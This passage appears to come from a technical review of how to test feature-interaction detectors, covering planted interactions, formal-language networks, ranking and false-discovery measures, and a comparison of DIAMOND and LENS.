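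NID uses only weights, so these figures don't show whether the false interactions were in the networks' predictions or only appeared in their weights. Gao and Sun looked at predictions. They trained pairs of networks on separate samples from an additive function and searched for interactions that both networks had learned. With 50 features and no minimum interaction strength, they found interactions in an average of 403 of the 1,225 feature pairs. The two networks shared no training data, so noise in one sample can't explain this. The training method itself tends to produce the same faint patterns.

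The patterns were very weak, with a median strength of 0.16% of the spread of the predictions (0.08% for XGBoost), whereas the true pairs in Gao and Sun's Sparse design had a median of 24%. A detector can still report such weak pairs. When Gao and Sun ran DIAMOND, Chen and colleagues' detector, with XGBoost on the additive function, 96% of the false pairs joined two features that both had main effects. They found that the model had represented a small part of $\sin x_6$ and $0.5x_7^2$ as an interaction between the two features.

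### Interactions that move to proxy pairs

Correlated features can also make a model depart from the formula. Gao and Sun's Pair-corr design, for example, has one interaction, $x_0x_1$, and a noisy copy of each of the two features. Their detector, LENS, lists a pair only if two models trained on separate data share its interaction at a minimum strength. It returned the true pair and two proxy pairs in 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost, but only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs with a neural network.

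The formula was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the models. Gao and Sun find that the proxies are interactions in the fitted XGBoost model, with about a seventh of the true pair's strength. The list is therefore correct for the model, although two thirds of it is wrong for the formula.

The network had also learned proxies, but weaker ones. When Gao and Sun lowered LENS's minimum strength from 2% to 1% of the spread of the predictions, the share of false pairs among those it listed for the network rose from 3% to 36%. Raising the minimum to 10% removed nearly all the XGBoost proxies but also 84% of the stronger true pairs in F1 to F10, because a threshold can't distinguish a proxy from a true interaction of the same strength.

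When one feature nearly duplicates another, a model may hardly use one of the two. In one case in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, $x_2$ nearly duplicates $x_1$, and the analysis labelled $x_2$ inactive in 72% of XGBoost's predictions. If an interaction is planted on a feature that has a near-copy, the model may therefore learn it through the copy instead.

### Networks that classify every string correctly

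A stronger guarantee comes from a task that no model can solve without the planted interaction. Jumelet and Zuidema used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They trained a network to decide whether a string was well formed or had one changed symbol, and continued until it classified every string correctly, both in the training data and in the 20% held out for testing.

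The simplest language has three symbols. The first two positions in a string hold the same symbol and the rest are random, so only the first two matter. To corrupt a string, the researchers change one of those two, as when `aabcb` becomes `cabcb`. The second language, Dyck-2, consists of properly nested round and square brackets, such as `([])()`. The researchers corrupt a string by replacing one bracket with any other. The answer key pairs each opening bracket with the one that closes it. A third language consists of palindromes, in which each symbol in the first half determines one in the second.

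The reported results come from a small LSTM, a network that processes a string one symbol at a time. It had a single layer of 20 hidden units. Small transformers, which use the architecture behind current language models, gave similar results.

To score a detector, Jumelet and Zuidema introduce the Average Relative Rank. Each row of the detector's table contains one symbol's interactions with the others. If $R_{ij}$ is the rank of symbol $j$ in the row for symbol $i$, from 0 for the lowest to $N-1$ for the highest, and $\mathcal I$ is the set of pairs in the answer key, then

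$$\mathrm{ARR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal I}\frac{R_{ij}}{N-1}.$$

Suppose a string has six brackets, and the correct partner ranks highest in four rows and second in two. The score is then $(4\times1+2\times0.8)/6=0.93$. A detector that ranks symbols at random scores about 0.5. The measure ignores how far the partner ranks ahead of the other symbols in interaction strength, and it can't show whether a detector reports interactions where none exist.

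The next table shows that the choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of detector. "Swapped" replaces each bracket with its counterpart of the other type. "Well-formed" and "corrupted" average the results over baselines drawn from well-formed and corrupted strings, respectively. "Conditional" draws the missing symbols from strings that match the symbols still present.

| Detector | Identical symbols: zeros | Well-formed | Corrupted | Dyck-2: zeros | Swapped | Well-formed | Conditional |
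|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | – |

Group ablation replaces both symbols at once and measures the change in output. Archipelago combines ArchDetect with a second step that scores whole groups of features. The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 on the first language but only 0.41 on Dyck-2.

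Swapping works so well for brackets because a bracket's second-order difference is larger with its partner than with any other bracket. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 for any other. Swapping one bracket of a matched pair breaks the string, but swapping both repairs it, so with all other brackets in place the second-order difference is $1-0-0+1=2$. For brackets from two different pairs, swapping both leaves two errors, and the difference is $1-0-0+0=1$. Brackets from different pairs therefore also interact under the definition used so far, and the answer key lists only the strongest interactions.

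That may be why Archipelago did badly on Dyck-2, since it merges overlapping pairs and could put most of a string into one group. Some of Archipelago's scores, and one of Integrated Hessians', are well below 0.5, which a detector with no information would not produce. The cause may be sign, since ranking signed scores puts a strong negative interaction at the bottom.

The baseline of zeros is a special case because it replaces a symbol's numerical code with zeros, an input that never occurred in training. Perfect accuracy on real strings doesn't show how the network responds to strings made partly of zeros, so a detector that uses this baseline may describe the network's behaviour correctly and still disagree with the grammar.

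### What perfect accuracy proves

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can only reach perfect accuracy by relying on the rules of the language. Part of this can be proved. Take two symbols, a and b, at the start of a string and keep the rest of the string fixed. Suppose the network's score had no interaction between the first two positions, so that it equals $g(\text{first})+h(\text{second})$, and that the network accepts a string if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. It must accept aa and bb, so

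$$g(a)+h(a)+g(b)+h(b)>2t.$$

It must also reject ab and ba, so

$$g(a)+h(b)+g(b)+h(a)\le 2t.$$

The two left-hand sides are the same sum, which is a contradiction. So any network that classifies all four strings correctly has an interaction between the two positions. The same argument applies to a matched pair of brackets, because the network must accept the pair when both are round or both are square and reject the two mixed versions.

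The proof doesn't rule out other interactions, and a network trained on Dyck-2 could learn some through a shortcut. Every well-formed string has as many opening as closing brackets of each type. Replacing a single bracket always makes these counts unequal for at least one type, so a network could reach perfect accuracy by counting brackets without checking their order. It would then accept `([)]`, which is badly nested but has the right counts. The corruption procedure never produces such a string, so the test data would not reveal the error.

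The detectors' results make pure counting unlikely. In `()()`, a counting network would treat the two closing brackets alike, so the first bracket would interact equally with both. No accurate detector could then rank the correct partner first every time, yet the Shapley interaction index averaged 1.000 with swapped brackets. Running the network on strings such as `([)]` would test for counting more directly, and adding them to the corrupted examples would remove the counting shortcut.

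### Networks built by hand

Setting a network's weights by hand avoids the question of what it learned in training. For inputs of 0 and 1, the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ computes logical AND, and its second-order difference is $1-0-0+0=1$. Jumelet and Zuidema call such a network a glass box and their own trained networks grey boxes. They cite Yiding Hao, who in 2020 used hand-built LSTMs for formal languages to test explanations of single features. Software can build larger examples by translating a short program into weights.

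A hand-built network adds little when a detector uses only predictions, because running the detector on a network that computes the formula exactly is the same as running it on the formula. For detectors that use weights or derivatives, the test is different, but the result depends on the builder's choices. For example, the two networks for $x_1+x_2$ discussed earlier have different NID scores. Hand-chosen weights also tend to be few and simple, whereas training produces many small weights. Hand-built networks are therefore useful for finding a definite error in a detector, but not for estimating how often it occurs in trained networks.

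### Planting interactions in recorded answers

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, avoid training in another way, by planting interactions in answers that language models have already given. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 invented people in India, each with six identity attributes such as gender, caste and religion, and asked models to rate every person on 82 questionnaire items. They wanted to find pairs of attributes whose combined effect on the ratings is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

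No one knows which interactions the real answers contain, so the researchers rebuilt them. Each person's new answer is the overall average, plus the average shift for each of the six attributes, plus the leftover part of that person's original answer with a random sign. This keeps the main effects and roughly the original amount of noise. An interaction shifts the leftovers of everyone with a certain pair of attributes in the same direction, so random signs cancel it. The researchers then planted an interaction of known size by shifting the answers of everyone with a chosen pair.

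Rahul and colleagues' test compares each of 738 pairs of attribute values with an additive prediction. It recovered 84% of interactions as large as one standard deviation of the residuals. A criterion common in audits recovered 32%, even after the researchers corrected its significance test. That criterion flags a pair if people with both attributes are further from the average than people with either one, so it misses an interaction that moves the ratings in a new direction. When the researchers planted an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations at a right angle to the combined main effects, their test found it 53% of the time and the criterion never did.

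The experiment also shows that rounding the answers can create interactions. Suppose a rating starts at 2.0 and each of two attributes adds 0.3. The four values are 2.0, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.6, with a second-order difference of zero. Rounded to whole numbers, they become 2, 2, 2 and 3, and the difference is 1. In datasets with no planted interactions, rounding pushed an average of about 3 of the 738 pairs noticeably away from additivity. The test then flagged at least one pair in 20% of these datasets, against a target of 5%. An answer key for rounded data should therefore come from the rounded values.

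Planting an interaction in recorded answers preserves realistic noise and main effects, but no model contains the interaction. The approach therefore suits methods that analyse a fixed table of answers, and can't test a detector that needs a model's weights, derivatives or new predictions.

### Checks on the fitted model

Before blaming a detector for missing a planted pair, one can compare the model's accuracy with the best an additive model could achieve. In Gao and Sun's Sparse design, the three products account for 76% of the function's variance, and no additive function can reproduce any part of them. A model that explains clearly more than 24% of the variance on new data must therefore have learned some interaction. This check is useless for the square-root term of F6, because its interaction accounts for only 0.03% of the variance, which is smaller than any ordinary prediction error.

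A more specific check is to compute second-order differences on the fitted model for the planted pair. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* gives a convenient form. Take an input $x$ and a sample of $n$ rows from the data, and write $x^{(i\leftarrow s)}$ for the input with feature $i$ replaced by its value in row $s$. The average difference is

$$\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left[f(x)-f\big(x^{(i\leftarrow s)}\big)-f\big(x^{(j\leftarrow s)}\big)+f\big(x^{(i,j\leftarrow s)}\big)\right].$$

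With 200 rows, this takes 601 predictions for one pair and one input. The same calculation on the generating function gives the expected value. For $5x_3x_4$ with independent features between 0 and 1, and an input where both are 0.9, the expected value is $5\times0.4\times0.4=0.8$. If the fitted model gives 0.75, it has learned the interaction and a detector should find it. If it gives 0.05, the detector may be right to leave the pair out. In Oh's experiments, the correlation between the fitted and exact values was 0.95 for the random forest and 0.97 for the other two models.

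As with other scores based on marginal sampling, one input is not enough. It is safer to use many inputs, averaging over the rows at each one before taking the absolute value. Averaging matters especially for trees, because their predictions change in steps. Oh used the same kinds of comparison to label how each feature acts in a prediction. Labels based on a majority of single rows agreed with the true function in only 42% to 52% of cases. Averaging over the rows and ignoring effects below a tenth of the output's standard deviation raised agreement to 95%.

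The same check works for pairs that a detector reports but that were not planted. If the model's second-order differences for such a pair are clearly non-zero, the detector has found a proxy or another product of training. If they are close to zero at every point tested, the detector is probably wrong.

For a language model, one can write the four versions of a prompt. Rahul and colleagues changed two identity attributes of a described person, separately and together, and kept everything else the same. They confirmed an interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 open models. In 12 of the 13, they also found an interaction between caste and class, which the main analysis had too few suitable people to test.

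Another option is to train again with the interaction forbidden. Additive Groves, the detector of Sorokina and colleagues, compares an unrestricted tree model with one that can't combine the two features. If the restricted model is clearly less accurate, the interaction helps to predict the data. Both versions need to be trained several times, because the same procedure gives a slightly different model each time. Gao and Sun ran a related method that leaves out each feature of a pair in turn, then both. On the Sparse design with 50 features, it returned 399 pairs on average, over 95% of them false, because it counted differences between separately trained models as interactions.

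A refit can also miss a true interaction when the features are correlated. In Gao and Sun's design with noisy copies, a model that can't combine $x_0$ and $x_1$ can still use the three proxy pairs, and the right combination of their products explains 96% of the variance of $x_0x_1$. The refitted model would therefore be almost as accurate, even if the original relied mainly on the true pair. For such data, second-order differences on the original model are better evidence of what it learned than a refit is.

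## Scoring a ranking or a list of pairs

Most detectors score every pair. The scores rank the pairs but don't show how many interact, so a user also has to choose a cutoff. The cutoff matters because following up a pair can be expensive. In UW-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*, Yang Lu, one of DIAMOND's developers, says biologists can't afford to check 100 or 1,000 gene interactions by experiment but might manage 10. A good ranking can still have a bad cutoff, so a test should score the ranking and the cutoff separately.

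### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a function has three pairs of features that truly interact. With 10 features there are 45 candidate pairs, and a detector ranks the true ones 1st, 2nd and 10th. With 50 features there are 1,225 candidates, and it ranks them 1st, 2nd and 60th.

| | 45 candidates | 1,225 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the true pairs | 1, 2, 10 | 1, 2, 60 |
| Precision at 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
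| Recall at 15 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Average precision | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ pairs that are true. Recall at $k$ is the share of all true pairs that appear in the top $k$. To get average precision, one takes the precision at the rank of each true pair and averages the results, which for 45 candidates gives

$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac11+\tfrac22+\tfrac3{10}\right)=0.77.$$

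AUC is the share of comparisons between a true and a false pair in which the true pair ranks higher. With 3 true pairs and 42 false pairs, there are $3\times42=126$ comparisons. Seven false pairs rank above the true pair at rank 10, and none rank above the other two true pairs, so the AUC is $1-7/126=0.94$.

With 50 features, a user who wants all three true pairs has to go through 57 false ones instead of seven, yet the AUC is higher. This happens because AUC equals one minus the average share of false items that score above a true item (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*). For the lowest-ranked true pair, that share is 7 of 42, or 17%, with 10 features and 57 of 1,222, or 5%, with 50. Irrelevant features add many false pairs that any reasonable detector ranks near the bottom, so the share can fall while the number of errors near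 the top grows.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots, which AUC summarises, can mislead when negatives far outnumber positives. They recommend plotting precision against recall, which average precision summarises in one number. McDermott and colleagues dispute the common rule that average precision is always better than AUC for imbalanced data. They show that the two measures differ in how much weight they give to errors near the top of the ranking. For example, if the true pairs rank 1st, 3rd and 10th among 45, moving the pair at rank 3 up one place raises average precision by 0.11, while moving the pair at rank 10 up one place raises it by only 0.01. AUC rises by 0.008 in both cases.

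Average precision suits interaction detection because users start at the top of the ranking and spend effort on each pair they follow up. But it depends on the number of candidates. If three candidate pairs are true interactions, a random ranking has an expected average precision of about 0.14 with 45 candidates and 0.008 with 1,225, whereas its expected AUC is 0.5 in both cases. Both measures are safest when comparing detectors on the same set of candidates.

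A fixed $k$ tolerates more false pairs on some functions than on others. Gao and Sun use recall at 15 to compare rankings on F1 to F10 and two other functions. F10 has six labelled pairs, so a detector can put nine false pairs in its top 15 and still score 1, but on F9, which has 15 labelled pairs, a single false pair in the top 15 lowers the score. Setting $k$ to the number of true pairs, as Oh did, avoids this problem.

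None of these measures works on a null design, and neither does the Average Relative Rank from the formal-language tests, because a null design has no true pairs to rank above the false ones.

### False discoveries and power

For a list, the basic measure of error is the false discovery proportion (FDP), the share of reported pairs that are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected FDP over repeated datasets, which a test estimates by averaging the FDP over many runs. In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) give the example that if a procedure keeps the FDR at 10% and makes 100 discoveries, then, roughly speaking, one can expect at most 10 of them to be false. The guarantee applies only to the average, so a particular list can have a higher proportion of false pairs.

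Power is the share of true pairs that the list contains. If a function has three true pairs and a detector returns all three plus one false pair, the FDP is 0.25 and the power is 1. An empty list has an FDP of zero by convention, so one should always report power as well, because a method that never reports anything has a perfect FDP.

On a null design every reported pair is false, so a run's FDP is 1 if it returns any pairs and 0 otherwise. The FDR is the average FDP, so here it equals the share of runs that return any pairs. A method that keeps the FDR below 0.2 must therefore return an empty list in more than 80% of runs.

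A method's failure to do this can be hard to see on functions with interactions. If a detector always adds two false pairs to its list, its FDP on a function where it also finds eight true pairs is $2/10=0.2$, which looks acceptable. On a null design, its FDP is 1 in every run.

The usual way to control the FDR starts from p-values. A pair's p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the pair did not interact. Testing 1,225 pairs at the 0.05 level would let about 61 false ones through by chance, so one needs a stricter rule. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sorts the $m$ p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most

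$$\frac{0.05\,k}{m\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1m\right)}.$$

It then keeps the $k$ pairs with the smallest p-values. The rule is valid under any dependence among the p-values, which matters here because they all come from the same model.

Keeping three of 1,225 pairs requires p-values below about 0.000016. One can get p-values for Friedman's $H^2$ by fitting an additive model, simulating new outcomes from it, and refitting the original kind of model to each simulated dataset. The p-value is calculated from the rank of the observed $H^2$ among the values from the refits. With 100 refits, the p-value can't fall below 1/101, so the procedure kept no pair in any of Gao and Sun's 440 runs. They calculate that 50 features would need about 63,000 refits, or five days on their graphics processor. Their comparison therefore uses a normal approximation, which can produce much smaller p-values from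 100 refits.

Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, get p-values without refitting the model. They alter two features separately and together in many test rows, then use a rank-based test of whether the joint effect tends to differ from the sum of the separate effects. On functions of 500 binary features with 50 planted interactions, the false discovery rate never exceeded the target of 0.05, and power rose from 0.13 with 32 test rows to 0.95 with 16,384.

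However, their "learned" model was the true function plus random noise, which lacks the faint, systematic interactions of a trained model. With enough rows, a test for any difference from zero would report many of those interactions too.

### How DIAMOND chooses a cutoff

Chen and colleagues designed DIAMOND to avoid p-values, which are hard to obtain for a complex model. It compares real pairs with artificial ones that can't be true interactions. The artificial features are knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced for linear regression. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended them to any relation between features and outcome.

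A knockoff must satisfy two conditions. First, it must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide, which is ensured by generating it without using the outcome. Second, swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs unchanged. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, the knockoff of $x_1$ must also have a correlation of 0.9 with $x_2$. A shuffled copy of $x_1$ fails this condition because it would have no correlation with $x_2$.

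Generating knockoffs requires knowing or estimating the joint distribution of the features. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that when the estimate is poor, the guarantee covers only those features whose knockoffs are adequate. Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND with deliberately bad knockoffs, made by shuffling each column, and found that it still kept the FDR below its target. But the features in their simulations were independent, and a shuffled copy of an independent feature is very nearly a valid knockoff. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that DIAMOND can control the FDR when features are correlated and their knockoffs are bad.

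DIAMOND trains a model on the real features and knockoffs together, so 50 features become 100 inputs. It then uses an existing detector, such as SHAP interaction values for trees, to score every pair of inputs except those that join a feature to its own knockoff. This leaves 1,225 pairs of real features and 3,675 pairs with at least one knockoff.

These scores aren't yet comparable, because many detectors favour pairs of important features and knockoffs are never important. DIAMOND therefore models each score $e_{ij}$ as

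$$e_{ij}=s_{ij}+g_i(e_i)+g_j(e_j)+b_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the importances of the two features on their own, $g_i$ and $g_j$ are smooth functions, $b_{ij}$ is a bias specific to the features, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A regression estimates the terms for main effects and bias, and what remains after subtracting them serves as the interaction score $s_{ij}$. When Chen and colleagues skipped this step, DIAMOND exceeded its target FDR.

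The last step is to choose a threshold. Let $K$ be the number of pairs above it with at least one knockoff, and $KK$ the number with two. DIAMOND estimates the number of false real pairs above the threshold as $K-2KK$. The reasoning depends on how many features in a false pair are relevant to the outcome:

- If neither feature is relevant, replacing one or both with knockoffs gives three artificial pairs that should score about as high. One of the three has two knockoffs, so $KK$ estimates the number of these false pairs, and they account for $3KK$ of the artificial ones.
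- If one feature is relevant, only replacing the other gives a comparable artificial pair. The remaining $K-3KK$ artificial pairs therefore estimate the number of these false pairs.

The two estimates add up to $K-2KK$. Suppose 20 real pairs and five artificial pairs score above the threshold, so $K=5$, and one of the five has two knockoffs, so $KK=1$. The estimate is $5-2\times1=3$ false pairs, or 15% of the 20 real pairs. DIAMOND uses the lowest threshold at which this share is at or below the target.

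The derivation does not cover false pairs in which both features are relevant but don't interact. Any artificial version of such a pair contains a feature with no main effect. The regression has to correct for this difference, and any part of the main effects that it doesn't remove can produce a false discovery.

Barber and Candès found that exact control requires adding 1 to the estimated number of false discoveries, which matters when a method makes very few discoveries. DIAMOND's formula for pairs doesn't do this. Suppose the outcome is pure noise and all 4,900 pairs are equally likely to have the highest score. A pair of real features then comes first a quarter of the time. When it does, no artificial pair scores higher, so the estimated share of false pairs is zero and DIAMOND returns a list, whatever the target. DIAMOND would therefore return a list in at least 25% of runs, even with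 perfect knockoffs.

Adding 1 would mean that the estimated share could normally meet a target of 0.2 only for lists of at least five pairs. On a function with three true pairs, the method would then return either nothing or a list with at least two false pairs.

### How LENS chooses a cutoff

Gao and Sun's LENS uses a second model as the control. It splits the data into three equal parts and uses the same learning algorithm to train a discovery model on one part and a confirmation model on another. The contexts for the test come from the third part.

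For each pair, LENS computes the partial dependence table of both models and removes the main effects, which leaves the residual tables $r_D$ and $r_C$. Unlike DIAMOND, it subtracts main effects from the predictions themselves and not from a detector's scores. It then computes the replication ratio

$$\theta=\frac{\langle r_D,r_C\rangle}{\langle r_D,r_D\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two tables cell by cell and averaging the products. If the confirmation model has the same pattern at half the size, $\theta$ is 0.5.

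The ratio depends on the arrangement of the residuals as well as their size. In the earlier table with one changed cell, the residuals for $x_2=0$ were 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3, with opposite signs for $x_2=1$. The confirmation model might instead have −13.3, 6.7 and 6.7, again with opposite signs for $x_2=1$. Both tables would then have a strength of 9.4, the square root of their interaction energy, but the average product would be −44.4, giving $\theta=-44.4/88.9=-0.5$.

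Random errors in the two models are independent, so they cancel on average in the product. However, a replication ratio doesn't measure how strong an interaction is. If both tables contain the same pattern multiplied by a tiny number, that number cancels in the ratio and $\theta$ is 1. Both models can share such a pattern even without a true interaction, as with the three-leaf tree described earlier. When Gao and Sun required only that $\theta$ exceed 0.25, LENS with XGBoost returned an average of 220 pairs on the Additive design with 50 features.

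LENS therefore also considers the reproduced strength, which is $\theta$ times the strength in the discovery model. This must be significantly greater than the largest of three numbers:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the discovery model;
- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions.

The third number, the floor, is needed because the other two shrink along with the interactions. This is why the neural networks shared 403 false pairs on the Additive design when there was no floor. On the Sparse design, the same rule returned 3.9 pairs on average, close to the correct three, because the true interactions there raise the typical strength.

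Each row in the third part of the data gives an estimate of $\theta$. From these estimates, LENS computes a p-value for every pair and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. In an example from French motor insurance, the interaction between vehicle age and brand had a strength of 0.151 in the discovery model and 0.118 in the confirmation model, well above the required 0.038. The fifth-strongest pair, vehicle age and region, fell from 0.060 to 0.002, below the required 0.015, so LENS rejected it.

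The strength floor alone let in too many false pairs. When Gao and Sun kept every pair whose strength in the discovery model was high enough, the XGBoost list for the Sparse design with 50 features grew from 3.0 to 6.1 pairs, half of them false. Requiring a strong interaction in both models, without comparing the patterns, still gave 5.9 pairs. The second model is therefore useful mainly for checking whether the pattern is the same.

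### The lists compared

Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND on F1 to F10, with 30 features and 20 repetitions for each function. DIAMOND kept the FDR within the target of 0.2 for every kind of model they tried. Three simpler ways of setting a cutoff exceeded that target, even though their power and AUC were high. The test functions did not include a null design.

Gao and Sun ran DIAMOND's official code on the same functions and confirmed the result, with an average FDP of 0.07 to 0.10. They then added their own designs, including null designs. The table shows their results, averaged over 20 runs per function. The Additive and Sparse designs have 50 features, and F1 to F10 have 30.

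| Method | Model | Additive: runs that return a pair | Sparse: pairs returned | Sparse: FDP | Sparse: power | F1–F10: FDP | F1–F10: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | XGBoost | 10% | 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| LENS | Neural network | 0% | 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| DIAMOND | XGBoost | 90% | 4.0 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Neural network | 65% | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
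| $H^2$ with refits | XGBoost | 100% | 73.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| FAST | Additive trees with pair terms | 30% | 20.0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The two sets of results for DIAMOND are compatible. It meets its target on functions with interactions, including the Sparse design, and misses it badly on the null design. Its lists of false pairs are short, averaging 2.6 pairs for XGBoost, so a few true pairs are enough to make the FDP look acceptable. Nearly all of the false pairs join two features that both have main effects, and DIAMOND's estimate of false pairs leaves out this case.

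Lowering the target from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced DIAMOND's FDP on the Sparse design with XGBoost only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.17. One would expect this if no artificial pair scores above the cutoff, because the estimated share of false pairs is then zero under either target.

Choosing a cutoff by predictive accuracy can include false pairs. FAST tries lists of up to 20 pairs and keeps the length with the lowest validation error. On the Sparse design, it kept 20 pairs in every run. Most of the false pairs contained one feature with a main effect, and adding a term for the pair improved the predictions by fitting part of that main effect.

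Gao and Sun developed LENS and chose the new designs, and parts of the comparison favour their method. The true pairs in the Sparse design are far above the 2% floor, so LENS keeps them easily. The 10% for LENS is only two of 20 runs, although the total across both additive designs, 7 of 120 XGBoost runs, supports a low rate. These caveats don't explain DIAMOND's 90%, which fell only to 85% when Gao and Sun ran DIAMOND with the same XGBoost settings as LENS.

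Correlated features cause errors in both methods. On the Pair-corr design with 50 features, LENS with XGBoost usually adds two proxy pairs. DIAMOND found the one true pair in only 55% of runs with XGBoost and 20% with a neural network. One likely reason for DIAMOND's misses is that knockoffs of strongly correlated features have to resemble the originals. Under Barber and Candès's conditions, if two features with a correlation of 0.9 are treated alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. A model can then use the knockoff in place of the real feature, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

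### Choosing the floor

The 2% floor affects LENS's lists much more than the significance level does. Raising the level from 0.01 to 0.2 changed none of the synthetic lists, because with thousands of test rows most pairs lie far from the boundary. The next table shows the results when Gao and Sun changed the floor. Power counts only the 64 pairs in F1 to F10 that are stronger than 2% of the function's spread. The false alarms come from both additive designs, with 10, 30 and 50 features.

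| Floor | Power, XGBoost | Power, neural network | Null runs with a false pair, XGBoost | Null runs with a false pair, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% | 45% |
| 2% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 6% | 7% |
| 3% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

Raising the floor from 1% to 2% removes most of the false alarms, but also 9% of the stronger pairs for XGBoost. Raising it from 2% to 5% removes the few remaining false alarms, but also more than a quarter of the stronger pairs for each model. The table omits the 40 weaker labelled pairs, nearly all of which the 2% floor also excludes.

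Gao and Sun chose the 2% floor using three pilot runs that they left out of the results. It was the lowest value they tried that kept false alarms below 10% and almost always recovered the Sparse design exactly. That choice depends on how faint the false patterns were for these models and sample sizes, so other data may need a different value. On a dataset of 10,459 credit applications, LENS returned an average of 10.4 pairs with a 1% floor, 2.0 with 2% and 0.2 with 3%.

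No benchmark can determine how large an interaction must be to matter in a particular application. Gao and Sun suggest that users set this minimum themselves, in the units of the model's output. In motor insurance, for example, a minimum of 0.01 on the logarithm of the claim rate would keep only interactions that change the rate by about 1% or more.

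## Comparing detectors on the same functions

Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which scores pairs of features using a network's weights, came first in its developers' 2017 test. In 2020, two of the same researchers ran it on four other functions, and it did about as well as chance on three of them. In a 2026 test, it beat Friedman's $H^2$ but finished far behind Integrated Hessians. The three tests used the same NID formula, but the functions, networks and measures of success varied.

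### F1 to F10

NID's developers drew 30,000 rows from each of the functions F1 to F10, trained on a third of them, and compared NID with four older methods. They computed $H^2$ on RuleFit, the rule-based model that Friedman and Popescu designed it for. Additive Groves tests a pair by refitting tree models. Two-way ANOVA and the hierarchical lasso fit a regression with product terms such as $x_1x_2$ and check which of these terms matter.

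Liu and colleagues later repeated the test to evaluate Persistence Interaction Detection (PID). They trained new networks with the same layer sizes and ran both NID and PID on them. The table gives the AUC for each function.

| Detector | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical lasso | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
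| Two-way ANOVA | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| $H^2$ on RuleFit | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Additive Groves | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| NID, 2017 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| NID, rerun in 2020 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
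| PID | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

NID's lead over Additive Groves in 2017 comes entirely from F5 and F6. On the other eight functions, Additive Groves averages 0.93 and NID 0.91. NID's developers also compared the two methods on a stricter measure, the share of true interactions of any size that rank above every false one. The two scored about equally on this measure, though NID ran orders of magnitude faster.

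The two regression methods do badly because they can find an interaction only if part of it correlates with the product of the two features. On inputs from −1 to 1, the term $(x_1x_4)^2$ in F4 has no correlation with $x_1x_4$, because positive and negative products give the same square. Of the eight true pairs in F5, only (4,5) and (6,7) have a part that correlates with their product. The lasso sets the coefficients of useless terms to exactly zero, so the other six pairs should tie with the false ones. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUC should be $(2+6\times\tfrac12)/8=0.625$, which is exactly the lasso's score on F5.

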